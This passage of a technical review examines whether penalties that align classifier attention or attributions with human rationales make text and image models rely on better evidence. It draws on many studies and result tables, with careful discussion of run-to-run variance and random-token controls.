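| Joint, rollout | 37.0 | 28.7 | 50.8 | 60.2 | 58.6 | 57.4 |
| Joint, gradient × input | 44.6 | 27.6 | 53.8 | 61.7 | 58.0 | 57.6 |
| Constrained, attention | 87.6 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 68.3 | 57.6 | 56.8 |
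| Constrained, rollout | 63.2 | 89.1 | 67.6 | 87.9 | 76.9 | 81.3 |
| Constrained, gradient × input | 63.9 | 42.9 | 81.5 | 74.8 | 61.3 | 64.8 |

Joint training on attention raised the AUC of attention from 35.6 to 78.6, but DecompX with the head went from 58.5 to 58.4, and rollout and gradient × input didn't change either. Constrained training raised the attention AUC further, to 87.6, and still left these three methods within about a point of where they started. Only the attention scores, then, suggest that the classifier learned to use the marked words.

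Joint training on the global methods hardly changed the scores, even the guided ones. Rollout went from 27.9 to 28.7. Constrained training raised rollout to 89.1 and also changed the scores of every other method. DecompX without the head, for example, rose from 57.5 to 81.3.

Ferreira and colleagues say that constrained gradient × input also affects all the attributions. The evidence for DecompX with the head is weak. Its AUC rose by less than three points, and its average precision rose from 59.8 to 60.4, with a standard deviation of 4.9 between runs.

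Two different rankings can agree with a rationale equally well, so an unchanged AUC doesn't rule out a change in the ranking. Ferreira and colleagues therefore also compared the rankings directly. For each text, they applied the same attribution method to an unpenalised and a penalised model and calculated the rank correlation. They used pairs of unpenalised models with different seeds as the reference, since those don't agree perfectly either. Joint training on attention clearly changed the ranking only for attention. Constrained training on either global method changed the rankings for every method.

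The results for individual layers fit the same pattern. Training on attention raised the AUC only in the top layer, while constrained training on rollout raised it in all layers, as expected from its recursive gradient term.

The attention penalty changed where the top layer attends, but the lower layers' scores stayed the same, so nothing seems to have moved into them. This is a simpler description than that of Ferreira and colleagues, who call the penalty "hacked" and say the model hides its implausible computations in the lower layers. The change in attention may matter little to the prediction if the CLS vector already contains most of the evidence when it reaches the top layer, because the residual connection would carry that evidence past the new attention weights.

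### Accuracy on other reviews

Ferreira and colleagues then tested the SST classifiers on four other sources. The table shows macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for positive and negative reviews, which is close to accuracy when the classes are balanced. The columns are ordered from shortest to longest texts, with the average number of tokens in brackets. The Movies column covers full-length film reviews from *ERASER* and includes the standard deviation between runs.

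| | SST test (25) | Amazon (107) | Yelp (168) | IMDb (288) | Movies (786) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 94.4 | 83.9 | 94.4 | 91.2 | 91.0 ± 4.4 |
| Joint, attention | 94.3 | 84.1 | 95.1 | 91.9 | 93.1 ± 2.4 |
| Joint, rollout | 94.1 | 84.2 | 94.8 | 91.9 | 92.7 ± 2.7 |
| Joint, gradient × input | 94.1 | 84.3 | 94.7 | 91.3 | 91.1 ± 3.4 |
| Constrained, attention | 94.5 | 83.4 | 94.5 | 90.7 | 90.6 ± 4.8 |
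| Constrained, rollout | 91.1 | 81.4 | 92.4 | 89.2 | 89.6 ± 2.7 |
| Constrained, gradient × input | 91.6 | 80.0 | 89.0 | 83.4 | 75.8 ± 15.1 |

Joint training on attention gave the best result on Movies, 93.1 against 91.0 without a penalty, although no attribution except ALTI and attention itself had changed. This is good evidence against the usual explanation for such gains, that the model has learned to rely more on the marked words. The gain itself is less certain, because with 15 runs each and this much variation, its standard error is about 1.3 points. Much of the improvement comes from having fewer bad runs, which also explains the smaller standard deviation. The gain disappeared with the stricter constrained training on attention.

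Ferreira and colleagues also conclude that the models which rely most on plausible words generalise worse. Scores fall on every source under constrained training with either global method. But constrained rollout lowered the score by 3.3 points on SST itself and by only 1.4 to 2.5 on the other sources, so it made the classifier worse in general rather than less robust to unfamiliar text. The loss on Movies is about as large as its standard error, though the losses on the other three sources are much too large to be chance.

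The two global methods also behave differently as texts get longer. With constrained rollout, the loss is largest on SST and smallest on Movies, whereas with constrained gradient × input it grows with each dataset of longer texts, from 2.8 points on SST to 15.2 on Movies. The gradient penalty may teach the network something that works only on texts about as short as those in training. But the datasets also differ in other ways, so five averages aren't enough to confirm this.

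On Movies, gradient × input is the only non-guided global check on the rollout models, because ALTI and DecompX could not process texts this long. Its AUC rose only from 58.1 to 59.3, compared with a rise from 50.7 to 67.6 on SST. There is little sign that the rollout penalty made the classifier rely more on the marked words in these long reviews, so it is hard to attribute a loss of accuracy on Movies to such reliance.

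Because Movies was the only other source with rationales, Ferreira and colleagues made a second set, Yelp-50. They marked the evidence in five short Yelp reviews by hand, gave these to Llama 3 8B as examples, had it mark 50 more reviews, and corrected its output where necessary. On Yelp-50, the attributions did carry over to some extent. Constrained rollout raised the score for DecompX with the head from 59.5 to 65.5.

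Without a penalty, the F1 score on Yelp-50 was 93.7. Constrained rollout scored lower, at 92.6, but constrained gradient × input and constrained attention scored higher, at 94.5 and 94.6. Yelp-50 has only 50 texts, so one review changes the score by about two points, and none of these differences means much. The same constrained gradient × input models lost more than five points on the 5,000 ordinary Yelp reviews, which are twice as long on average.

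### Attempts to predict accuracy on new sources

Even with the same settings, some runs do much better on Movies than others. If matching human rationales more closely made a classifier more robust, the match should help predict which runs do well. Ferreira and colleagues tried three predictors of a run's F1 on other sources: its F1 on SST, its rationale AUC on SST, and its rationale AUC on the new source. None correlated clearly with it, and other attribution methods and measures of agreement did no better on SST.

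This is a problem for anyone who has to choose a model without labelled data from the new source, but it is weaker evidence about reliance. Without a penalty, the AUC of DecompX with the head has a standard deviation of only 1.6 points between runs, and joint training barely changes its average. A predictor that varies so little can't show much correlation even if reliance matters.

### Do the attributions measure reliance?

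Ferreira and colleagues never removed words from a text to see whether a penalised model needed them. They inferred reliance from attributions, and one of their own comparisons shows why this is risky. The models they trained on the explanation loss alone, to set the bounds, never learned to classify reviews. These are the rationale AUCs for two of them, next to the constrained rollout models, which did:

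| | Gradient × input | ALTI | DecompX with head | DecompX without head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 50.7 | 59.0 | 58.5 | 57.5 |
| Constrained, rollout | 67.6 | 87.9 | 76.9 | 81.3 |
| Rollout penalty only | 72.9 | 88.2 | 77.1 | 83.3 |
| Attention penalty only | 53.2 | 78.2 | 52.0 | 53.0 |

Rollout doesn't depend on the classification head, so in the third row the head kept its initial random weights. DecompX still gave this model an AUC of 77.1, slightly higher than the working classifier's. A model can evidently score highly without using the marked words to choose a label. A high score means that those words tend to contribute more than others to the final CLS vector, and so to anything computed from it.

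This is still informative about a working classifier, because its head can use only what reaches the CLS position. But even if "film" ranks below every marked word, its contribution may be large enough to decide a close case.

The methods also overlap, because ALTI, DecompX and rollout all use the attention weights of every layer. A penalty on rollout therefore directly trains some of the numbers used to compute the other two. The effect of this overlap can be large. In the last row, training on top-layer attention alone raised ALTI by 19 points, while both forms of DecompX fell below their starting values. ALTI's smaller rise under joint training on attention is therefore poor evidence of greater reliance on the rationale words.

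For constrained rollout, the rise is 29 points with ALTI, 24 with DecompX without the head, 18 with DecompX with the head, and 17 with gradient × input. The rise is smaller for methods that have less in common with rollout, but it doesn't vanish. Some overlap with rollout is unavoidable, since information from a word can reach the CLS position only through attention. Constrained rollout probably did make the classifier depend more on marked words in SST reviews, though by less than the rollout score suggests.

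Deleting words would test this more directly. One could remove the marked words from each review, record how far the probability of the correct label falls, and compare the penalised models with the unpenalised ones. If the penalty worked as intended, the probability should fall further in the penalised models, and deleting the same number of unmarked words should lower it less than in the unpenalised ones. Ferreira and colleagues ran deletion tests, but only on models without a penalty, to find out which attributions were most faithful. An attribution that is faithful for those models may be less faithful after training has pushed the attention weights towards a target. Deletion results could also differ simply because a penalised model reacts differently to broken sentences.

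These results come from one pretrained model and one task. Ferreira and colleagues think other tasks are unlikely to behave differently, but results from Kamp and colleagues give some reason for caution, at least about accuracy. They penalised last-layer attention in four models on 14 tasks, eight of which only required detecting a kind of phrase or name in a sentence. The penalty improved average F1 on six tasks each for BERT and GPT-Neo, seven for Pythia and eight for ModernBERT. With three runs per setting, many of these gains were not consistent.

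They also measured the effect of each text's unmarked words by deleting them and recording the change in the probability of the correct label. On the tasks where the penalty had helped most, it improved predictions mainly for texts whose unmarked words raised that probability, except with ModernBERT. This fits poorly with the idea that the penalty works by making models concentrate on the marked words. But they didn't check non-guided attributions, so the result can't show what the penalised models relied on.

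### Guiding image classifiers

Similar penalties have had more encouraging results on image classifiers, where an outline or box around the object serves as the rationale and the background corresponds to the unmarked words.

In *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (2023), Rao, Böhle and colleagues trained networks to recognise objects in everyday photographs. They penalised attributions either at the input pixels or at the output of the last convolutional layer, and measured what share of the positive attribution fell inside the objects' bounding boxes. Penalising attributions at the last layer raised this share in every type of network. In B-cos networks, which are designed to be easier to interpret, penalising attributions at later layers also improved the attributions at the pixels. The results were often nearly as good as those from penalising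 the pixel attributions directly, and training was up to twice as fast.

This looks like the opposite of the result for text, where training on the top layer didn't change the input-level attributions, probably because the two kinds of last-layer attribution measure different things. Top-layer attention ignores the content of the value vectors and how the classification head uses it. In an ordinary ResNet-50, only an average over positions and a linear classifier follow the last convolutional layer, so gradient × input at that layer accounts for the whole class score apart from a constant. The penalty therefore still covers a shortcut if training changes the content or the head. Each position in a convolutional network also draws mainly on the nearby part of the image, whereas a transformer can fill the position of "wonderful" with content from anywhere in the review.

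Rao and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't depend on attributions. In the Waterbirds-100 training images, land birds always appear on land and water birds always on water. The test set also contains birds on the wrong background, so a network that relies on the background will misclassify them. The guided networks had boxes for only 1% of the training images. Rao and colleagues report these accuracies for the loss that rewards attribution inside the box:

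| | Land birds on water | Water birds on land | All test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50, no guidance | 39.6 | 53.7 | 70.8 |
| Guided at the pixels | 42.4 | 47.9 | 71.2 |
| Guided at the last layer | 56.1 | 60.7 | 78.1 |
| B-cos network, no guidance | 37.2 | 43.4 | 68.7 |
| Guided at the pixels | 40.4 | 56.1 | 71.2 |
| Guided at the last layer | 41.0 | 53.1 | 71.1 |

Guidance at the pixels made the ordinary network worse at recognising water birds on land, while guidance at the last layer worked much better. Rao and colleagues found that pixel-level attributions in ordinary networks are noisy, and suggest that this makes them hard to optimise. An attribution traced all the way to the input is evidently not always a good training target. The figures for the guided networks are averages over four runs and the others over only two, and some vary by several points.

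Chefer, Schwartz and Wolf (2022), in *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness*, are closer to the text experiments because they use transformers. They fine-tune a trained classifier on 1,500 images with the object outlined. To compute the relevance map, they multiply each attention weight by the gradient of the class score with respect to that weight, keep the positive products, average them over the heads, and combine the layers much as rollout does. One loss term pushes relevance in the background towards 0, and a weaker one pushes relevance on the object towards 1. A third term rewards confidence in the class the model already predicts, which helps preserve its ability to classify.

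Over seven models, accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell by an average of 0.8 points. It rose by 5.8 points on ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, and by 5.0 on ObjectNet, which varies backgrounds and viewpoints. Chefer and colleagues also tried plain last-layer attention and rollout as the guided map:

| | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
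|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, before fine-tuning | 81.5 | 16.0 | 35.1 |
| Last-layer attention | 80.9 | 21.7 | 40.0 |
| Rollout | 79.3 | 23.4 | 40.9 |
| Gradient-weighted map | 80.3 | 24.1 | 42.2 |
| DeiT-B, before fine-tuning | 80.8 | 12.9 | 31.4 |
| Last-layer attention | 81.0 | 15.4 | 34.0 |
| Rollout | 80.8 | 14.4 | 32.6 |
| Gradient-weighted map | 80.5 | 17.2 | 35.9 |

Last-layer attention, the only local method here, produced a good part of the improvement in both models and did better than rollout in DeiT-B. So a local penalty can improve accuracy on unusual images, just as joint training on attention improved the average F1 on Movies. Neither result shows whether reliance changed without a check on what the models used. But Chefer and colleagues ran perturbation tests on models fine-tuned with the gradient-weighted map, and report that the new maps still reflected the models' reasoning.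 The evidence that reliance changed is therefore stronger for these models than for the text classifiers.

### Why guidance cost less accuracy on images

Most of the difference probably comes from how strongly each study regularised its models. Chefer and colleagues chose the highest learning rate that reduced validation accuracy by no more than 2–3%, so a large loss of accuracy was very unlikely. Their relevance maps also changed only moderately. In ViT-B, the overlap between the relevance map and the true outline (mean intersection over union) rose from 58.3% to 65.8%. In their constrained runs, Ferreira and colleagues instead fixed the match with the rationales near its maximum and accepted the resulting accuracy.

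Image guidance also reduces accuracy sharply when nothing in training protects it. With only the background term, ViT-B fell from 81.5% to 66.0% on ImageNet. Rao and colleagues found a general trade-off between accuracy and attribution inside the boxes, although some networks improved on both. They tried three penalty weights and reported the best trade-offs among all the checkpoints, which included many mild settings. The comparable mild setting for text is joint training, which also barely reduced accuracy on SST. It remains unclear why mild guidance on rollout or gradient × input changed so little in the text classifiers.

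It might also help that some image penalties constrain the network less. The box loss of Rao and colleagues rewards attribution anywhere inside the box, while the targets for the text classifiers give every marked word the same score. The evidence for this explanation is mixed. When Chefer and colleagues dropped the term that encourages uniform relevance on the object, ViT-B's ImageNet accuracy stayed at about 80%. It returned to 81.5% when they dropped the background term instead, so most of the drop in accuracy came from suppressing the background.

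That suggests the annotations differ in what they leave out. The outline of a bird contains nearly everything needed to identify the bird. A sentiment rationale often omits words that a classifier needs, such as "but" in "dull plot but wonderful cast", so suppressing the unmarked words removes more of the useful evidence. Images have the same problem when context matters. Chefer and colleagues found that, on ImageNet-A, their method most harmed the classification of pool tables, which tend to appear behind other objects.

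Guidance also had more to correct in the image tests. The training images in Waterbirds-100 contain a deliberate shortcut, and half of the kinds of test image contradict it. Rao and colleagues point out that ordinary photographs have the same misleading cues in training and testing, so ignoring them may not help. SST and Movies are both film-review datasets, and nobody has identified a shortcut that works in one and fails in the other.

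## Why accuracy on new domains sometimes improves

Experiments have found that explanation penalties often improve accuracy by a similar amount when random words replace the ones people marked, though not always. Before these experiments, most researchers who reported gains assumed that the human rationales had trained the models to rely on better evidence. Researchers had reported such gains for years before Ferreira and colleagues checked what the penalised models relied on.

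### The early gains

Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, proposed judging an explanation by how much it helps a second model learn to predict the first one's decisions. They began with human explanations, to confirm that good ones help at all. They trained BERT on film reviews with human labels and penalised the KL divergence between the rationale and the top layer's attention. The table shows accuracy in percent on unseen reviews:

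| Training reviews | 600 | 900 | 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 75.5 | 79.0 | 81.1 |
| Labels, plus predicting the rationale as a second task | 75.2 | 80.0 | 82.5 |
| Labels, plus the attention penalty | 81.5 | 83.1 | 84.0 |

Training on 600 reviews with the penalty gave about the same accuracy as training on 1,200 without it. The gain from the penalty fell from 6.0 to 2.9 points as the training set doubled.

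Stacey and colleagues tested whether any such gain would remain with 550,000 training examples, and whether it would carry over to new sources. They trained BERT on SNLI, which consists of premise and hypothesis pairs, and averaged the accuracy over 25 runs. SNLI-hard contains the SNLI test pairs that a model misclassifies when given only the hypothesis. MNLI has pairs from other sources, HANS has pairs on which common syntactic shortcuts fail, and ANLI has pairs that people wrote to be difficult for models.

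| | No penalty | Penalty on three heads | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 89.77 | 90.17 | 3.9% |
| SNLI-hard | 79.36 | 80.15 | 3.8% |
| MNLI | 72.40 | 73.28 | 3.2% |
| HANS | 56.83 | 58.42 | 3.7% |
| ANLI | 31.81 | 31.41 | −0.6% |

The gains on SNLI and MNLI are small but very unlikely to be due to chance. The gain on HANS is no longer significant after a correction for the number of test sets. Earlier attempts to use the same explanations had mostly failed. One of these, a pipeline of four models, gained a point on SNLI but lost 0.85 points on MNLI when Stacey and colleagues rebuilt it with BERT.

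The gain on SNLI-hard is twice as large as on SNLI, and Stacey and colleagues suggest that the penalty made the model consider the premise more. In the layer below the guided one, the premise's share of the CLS position's attention rose from 31% to 55%, so the change went beyond the top layer. But SNLI-hard also has twice as many errors to correct. As a share of each test set's errors, the improvement was nearly the same on four of the five sets, which looks more like a slight general improvement than the loss of a particular shortcut.

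Joshi and colleagues reported much larger gains. They trained BigBird on SST or on e-SNLI, which is SNLI with human rationales, and tested it on other datasets. The table shows accuracy for the film and restaurant reviews and macro F1 for the two inference datasets, with standard deviations over three runs:

| | SST | Yelp | Movies | e-SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 94.2 ± 0.8 | 92.1 ± 2.7 | 89.8 ± 6.8 | 76.2 ± 1.3 | 46.2 ± 4.4 |
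| Attention, absolute error | 93.9 ± 0.9 | 94.8 ± 0.2 | 96.2 ± 2.0 | 76.9 ± 0.9 | 50.3 ± 3.1 |
| Gradient × input, absolute error | 94.1 ± 0.4 | 94.6 ± 0.3 | 95.5 ± 1.3 | 78.8 ± 1.0 | 52.4 ± 4.5 |
| Gradient × input, order loss | 94.4 ± 0.1 | 88.0 ± 6.4 | 84.5 ± 10.2 | 79.1 ± 0.9 | 55.3 ± 3.6 |

Attention guidance with absolute error raised accuracy on Movies by more than six points and left accuracy on SST about the same. Gradient × input with order loss raised F1 on MNLI by nine points but lowered accuracy on Movies by five. Penalties on a separately trained explanation network did worse still, and one of them lowered accuracy on Movies to 74.7.

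### How far the baseline can be trusted

The baseline on Movies has a standard deviation of 6.8 points over three runs. Two runs at about 94 and one at 82 would produce that spread and the average of 89.8. Given the spread in both the baseline and the penalised model, the 6.3-point gain has a standard error of about 4.1 points, so it could easily be chance. The penalised models are unlikely to have just been lucky, because all six attention penalties reached between 94.8 and 96.7. But Joshi and colleagues compared all six with the same three baseline runs, so one bad baseline run would inflate every gain. With 15 runs, Ferreira and colleagues found a gain of only two points for attention guidance.

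The improvement on MNLI is better supported, since its standard error is about 3.3 points, but it started from an F1 of only 46. The unpenalised BERT of Stacey and colleagues classified 72% of MNLI pairs correctly. Although accuracy and F1 are different measures, the gap suggests that the baseline was poorly trained and had a lot of room for improvement. The same penalty also raised the score on e-SNLI itself by three points.

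Joshi and colleagues compared 18 penalties on four new datasets, making 72 comparisons. At their 5% significance threshold, three or four of these would appear significant by chance even if no penalty had any effect.

Their other tests are more informative about what the models learned. Contrast sets pair a text with an edited version that has a different label. On pairs of IMDb film reviews, attention guidance with absolute error raised the share of pairs with both versions correct from 73.9% to 81.3%. In almost every remaining failure, the classifier gave both versions the same label. Such failures fell from about 26% to 18% of all pairs, so the penalised classifier responded more often to the words that the editors had changed. We would expect this if it had learned better reasons, but any other improvement to the classifier might have the same effect. Language inference did not improve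 in this way. The model trained with the penalty that scored best on MNLI got both versions right in 16.2% of cases, compared with 16.8% without a penalty.

### Better reasons, noise or fewer bad runs

A gain on new sources has at least three possible explanations. The one that motivated explanation regularisation is that the model relies more on the marked words, which mean the same thing in every source, and less on quirks of the training texts. If so, the penalty should help most where a shortcut fails, and using random words as rationales should not improve accuracy.

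Another explanation is that the penalty acts as noise. A classifier with a hundred million parameters can memorise a few hundred reviews, and an additional constraint on its attention may make this harder. If so, random words would help about as much as human rationales, the gain would be largest with little training data, and the classifier would fit the training labels less closely.

The gain could also come from fewer bad training runs, as much of it did for Ferreira and colleagues. Either of the other explanations could still be true, because this one covers which runs improve but not why. In Joshi and colleagues' results, attention guidance reduced the spread between runs from 6.8 to 2.0 points on Movies and from 2.7 to 0.2 on Yelp. If the penalty leaves the best runs unchanged, it doesn't help someone who trains several models and can identify a good one.

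### Training on the wrong words

Stacey and colleagues tried to rule out the noise explanation by shuffling the target attention weights among the words within the premise and within the hypothesis. This kept the total target attention on each sentence the same. Accuracy fell to 89.5% on SNLI, 78.8% on SNLI-hard and about 71.4% on MNLI, all below the model without a penalty. On this task, then, the penalty helped only when it directed attention to the right words, and directing more attention to the premise was not enough.

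The opposite result came from visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about pictures. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, examined two methods, HINT and SCR. Both use gradients to make the answer more sensitive to the image regions that people consider relevant. They had improved accuracy by 8 to 10 points on VQA-CPv2, a dataset in which the common answers to each type of question differ between training and testing. Shrestha and colleagues repeated the training with the relevant and irrelevant regions swapped and with random regions:

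| | HINT, training | HINT, test | SCR, training | SCR, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 84.0 | 40.1 | 84.0 | 40.1 |
| Relevant regions | 73.9 | 48.2 | 75.9 | 49.1 |
| Irrelevant regions | 71.2 | 48.0 | 75.7 | 49.2 |
| Random regions, fixed | 72.0 | 48.1 | 70.0 | 49.1 |
| Random regions, new in every epoch | 71.9 | 48.1 | 69.6 | 49.2 |

The choice of regions favoured by the penalty made no difference to test accuracy. On about 90% of questions, models guided by relevant regions and models guided by random ones were either both right or both wrong. Shrestha and colleagues then dropped the regions and instead added a loss, on a fixed 1% of the training examples, that pushed the score of every possible answer towards zero. A model trained with this crude penalty reached 48.9% accuracy on the test set.

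The fall in training accuracy helps explain this. Suppose most training questions that begin "What sport" have the answer "tennis", and most test questions do not. Anything that makes the model answer "tennis" less often then lowers training accuracy and raises test accuracy. On VQAv2, where the common answers are the same in training and test, HINT and SCR with relevant regions lowered accuracy on held-out questions from 64.4% to 61.3%. General protection against overfitting should have helped there too, so the benefit depended on a test set designed to have different common answers from the training data.

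Guidance by relevant regions made the models rely slightly more on those regions. But when the models answered correctly, the most influential region was among the three most relevant only 30% of the time with HINT and 20% with SCR.

In the text experiments of Joshi and colleagues, a milder substitution also made little difference. They replaced the rationale for each SST review with all the words in the review that appear on general lists of sentiment words. On Movies, gradient × input guidance with absolute error reached 95.8% with the lists and 95.5% with individual rationales. Attention guidance reached 94.3% with the lists and 96.2% with individual rationales. This is weak evidence about the effect of noise, because the lists still pick out sentiment words. But it suggests that nobody needs to annotate each review separately, at least on SST, where the rationales are already close to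 lists of emotive phrases.

### Random tokens as rationales

Herrewijnen and colleagues ran the most extensive comparison for text. They trained BERT and DeBERTa, a later model of the same type, to classify sentiment, hate speech and stance (whether a text is for or against something). The penalty applied to the last layer's attention from the CLS position, averaged over the heads. For the control, they trained the models to attend to random tokens instead, picking as many in each text as people had marked and using only unmarked ones where possible. They describe this baseline as unexplored, although the shuffled targets of Stacey and colleagues are very similar.

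Each version was trained on 100, 200 and 500 texts and on the full training set, with three runs at each size. The table covers BERT classifiers trained on film reviews and tested on other film reviews and on Yelp. It gives macro F1, in percent, averaged over the five scoring functions tested.

| Training reviews | Film: no penalty | Film: human | Film: random | Yelp: no penalty | Yelp: human | Yelp: random |
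|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 57 | 62 | 55 | 46 | 53 | 54 |
| 200 | 48 | 66 | 64 | 44 | 58 | 57 |
| 500 | 74 | 89 | 87 | 53 | 76 | 74 |
| 1,472 | 92 | 93 | 91 | 79 | 80 | 79 |

With 500 training reviews, penalties based on random tokens improved F1 on Yelp by 21 points, and those based on human rationales improved it by 23, so most of the improvement does not depend on which words were marked. With the full training set, neither kind of penalty made much difference. Human rationales had a small advantage on the film reviews, where they were ahead in 14 of the 20 combinations of scoring function and training size, and random tokens were ahead in five.

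Bad runs account for much of the large gain at 500 reviews. Without a penalty, the standard deviation on the film reviews was 16 points, compared with at most 7 for any of the penalised versions. Random tokens reduced the spread as much as human rationales did, so a penalty can prevent bad runs even when the rationales are uninformative. The baseline also did worse with 200 reviews than with 100, which suggests that training often failed at these sizes. Herrewijnen and colleagues searched for a separate learning rate for each kind of penalty and for the baseline, so a poorly chosen learning rate for the baseline could explain part of the difference.

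The penalty did not improve performance on new sources for hate speech, and made it worse for DeBERTa trained on all the film reviews. A different penalty, which only encourages the model to spread its attention over all the tokens, gave about the same results as no penalty.

### Why random tokens hurt in one study and helped in another

Different targets may explain why random tokens helped here but hurt in the language inference experiment. Stacey and colleagues put all the target attention on the marked words, so shuffling moved most of it to the wrong places. Herrewijnen and colleagues used softmax targets, which give a marked token only e ≈ 2.7 times the target of an unmarked one.

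The film reviews average 489 tokens, of which 33 are marked. Each marked token gets a target of 0.0050 and each of the others 0.0018, so the marked tokens together get only 16% of the target attention. If we mark 33 other tokens instead, about 90% of the target attention stays where it was. For the three scoring functions that use this target, the human and random versions of the penalty therefore have nearly the same target.

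The penalties also changed attention very little on these reviews. With the full training set, the rationale AUC of attention was 64 without a penalty and between 63 and 70 with human rationales, depending on the scoring function. This would help explain why the choice of words matters so little. These experiments are good evidence that a weak attention penalty can improve accuracy without teaching the model better reasons, but they don't rule out that a stricter penalty would teach it better reasons.

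The amount of data also differs. Overfitting is a serious problem with a few hundred reviews, so anything that limits it may help. There is much less overfitting to prevent when training on half a million sentence pairs, and a penalty on the wrong words would mostly interfere with learning.

### SHAP and shuffled labels

Herrewijnen and colleagues checked the penalised models with SHAP, an attribution method that doesn't use attention weights or gradients. It hides different combinations of words and estimates how much each word changes the prediction on average. They applied SHAP to 100 test texts for most datasets and measured how well its scores agreed with the human rationales.

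Across all their models, attention's rationale AUC did not correlate with SHAP's. In the film-review classifiers trained on the full set with KL divergence, for example, attention had an AUC of 70 with human rationales and 55 with random tokens, while SHAP had 60 and 61. SHAP agreed better with the rationales in models that classified more accurately, whether or not they were trained with a penalty. This fits what Ferreira and colleagues found for attention guidance, using other attribution methods.

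Herrewijnen and colleagues tested the noise explanation by shuffling the labels of the training texts. The words then contain no information about the labels, so a model can fit the training data only by memorising it. Without a penalty, BERT began memorising after about 100 training steps and DeBERTa after about 70. The penalised models did not, and their loss curves looked similar with human rationales and with random tokens.

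This shows that the penalty makes memorising harder, which could improve accuracy on new texts. It is less clear that "noise" is the right word, because noise usually changes every time the model sees an example, as in the image experiment, which used new random regions in every epoch. Matching a fixed rationale, human or random, is a second task that competes with the first for the same parameters. If this only slows learning, stopping training earlier or lowering the learning rate might have the same effect without rationales.

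The test also covers only part of the question, because human rationales could outperform random tokens only if the labels are real. Shuffled labels have no good reasons behind them for a model to learn.

### A planted punctuation shortcut

Human rationales were more useful when Herrewijnen and colleagues planted a shortcut in the data. They altered 25%, 50% or 75% of a set of 500 film reviews. In the positive ones, they changed every full stop and question mark to an exclamation mark. In the negative ones, they changed every full stop and exclamation mark to a question mark. A classifier can label the altered reviews perfectly from the punctuation alone.

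They tested the classifiers on reviews with the same cues, on reviews with the cues reversed, and on unaltered reviews. A classifier that follows the punctuation gets nearly every reversed review wrong. All versions of BERT scored 99% or more with the same cues. The table shows macro F1 in percent on the other two test sets, averaged over three runs, with squared error as the scoring function:

| Training reviews altered | 25% | 50% | 75% |
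|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed cues, no penalty | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Reversed cues, random tokens | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Reversed cues, human rationales | 27 | 7 | 1 |
| Unaltered, no penalty | 89 | 83 | 55 |
| Unaltered, random tokens | 86 | 80 | 57 |
| Unaltered, human rationales | 90 | 86 | 83 |

With a quarter of the reviews altered, human rationales raised F1 on the reversed cues from 7 to 27, while random tokens raised it only to 9. Noise can't easily explain this difference. A general shift of attention away from the punctuation can't explain it either, because Herrewijnen and colleagues never selected exclamation or question marks as random tokens, so both penalties gave the planted marks a low target. Only the human rationales pointed to the words that express an opinion.

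But an F1 of 27 is still far below the score of about 50 that guessing would give. Even the best of these BERT classifiers classified most reviews by their punctuation rather than their words.

At 75%, human rationales raised F1 on unaltered reviews from 55 to 83, but the classifier still failed almost completely when the cues were reversed. This can happen if the classifier learns to use the words but keeps relying on the punctuation. Suppose the planted marks shift the class score by 4 and the words shift it by 0.5. If the penalty raises the contribution of the words to 3, the classifier can judge unaltered reviews much more reliably. It still gets reversed cues wrong, because 3 is less than 4. A user who tested the classifier only on unaltered reviews would wrongly conclude that the penalty had stopped it from relying on the punctuation.

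The advantage of human rationales also depended on the scoring function. With 75% of the reviews altered, KL divergence gave an F1 on unaltered reviews of 82 with human rationales and 62 with random tokens. Absolute error gave 78 and 43, respectively. With order loss, random tokens did just as well, scoring 77 against 76 for human rationales. DeBERTa was less prone to learn the shortcut in the first place.

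With human rationales, a stronger penalty (larger λ) also clearly improved F1 on the reversed cues when half of the reviews were altered. This benefit would not show up on held-out data with the same shortcut.

### A change that SHAP missed

SHAP barely reflected this improvement. With 75% of the reviews altered and squared error as the scoring function, human rationales raised attention's rationale AUC from 49 to 69, but SHAP's only from 54 to 55. F1 on unaltered reviews rose by 28 points in the same comparison, so the classifier must have used the words differently.

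The problem probably lies more with the measure than with SHAP. Herrewijnen and colleagues scored SHAP by its agreement with the human rationales and did not report how much weight it gave to the planted punctuation marks. Rationale AUC compares the tokens in the rationale with all the other tokens, few of which are punctuation. Suppose 25 of the 456 non-rationale tokens in a typical review are punctuation marks. Even if all 25 fell from the top of the ranking to the bottom, the AUC would rise by only 5.5 points. It would not change if the rationale words contributed six times as much as before but kept their places in the ranking.

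For this reason, an unchanged rationale AUC is weak evidence that a model's reliance has not changed. This includes the AUC for the non-guided attributions of Ferreira and colleagues, although they also compared the rankings directly. The planted-shortcut test is more direct because researchers change the reviews and record what the classifier predicts. But they have to know the shortcut beforehand, and in ordinary training data they usually don't.

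### Do more informative rationales help more?

If models learn from the content of rationales, rationales that contain more of the evidence should help them more. Kamp and colleagues tested this with sufficiency, which they measured as the change in a classifier's probability for the correct label when its input is only the rationale. They expected attention penalties to work best on datasets where this change was small.

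The correlation for BERT was moderate and in the expected direction (−0.49), but with only six datasets it was far from significant (p = 0.33). The correlation was weak or absent for the other three models. Results on individual texts did not support the idea either. Where there was a clear pattern, models did better on texts whose unmarked words also contributed to the correct label.

One comparison suggests that it is better to mark too many words as evidence than too few. Several people annotated each text in the hate speech dataset, so Kamp and colleagues could use either the words that anyone had marked or only those that everyone had marked. The larger set led to greater improvements in most cases. Words on which annotators disagree may still contain useful evidence, and a rationale limited to words that everyone marked would train the model to ignore them.

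The penalty also did not reliably make runs with different random seeds agree more on individual texts. This is consistent with the smaller spread in accuracy on Movies, since two runs can have the same accuracy and make different mistakes. But it gives little support to the idea that rationales lead every run to rely on the same reasons.

The clearest gain on new material came from a dataset where the task is to decide whether a sentence about a topic such as the minimum wage contains an argument. Classifiers for this task tend to learn the vocabulary of the training topics instead of the general features of arguments. The penalty improved BERT's F1 by 14% when the test sentences were about different topics from the training sentences, and by 1% when the topics were the same.

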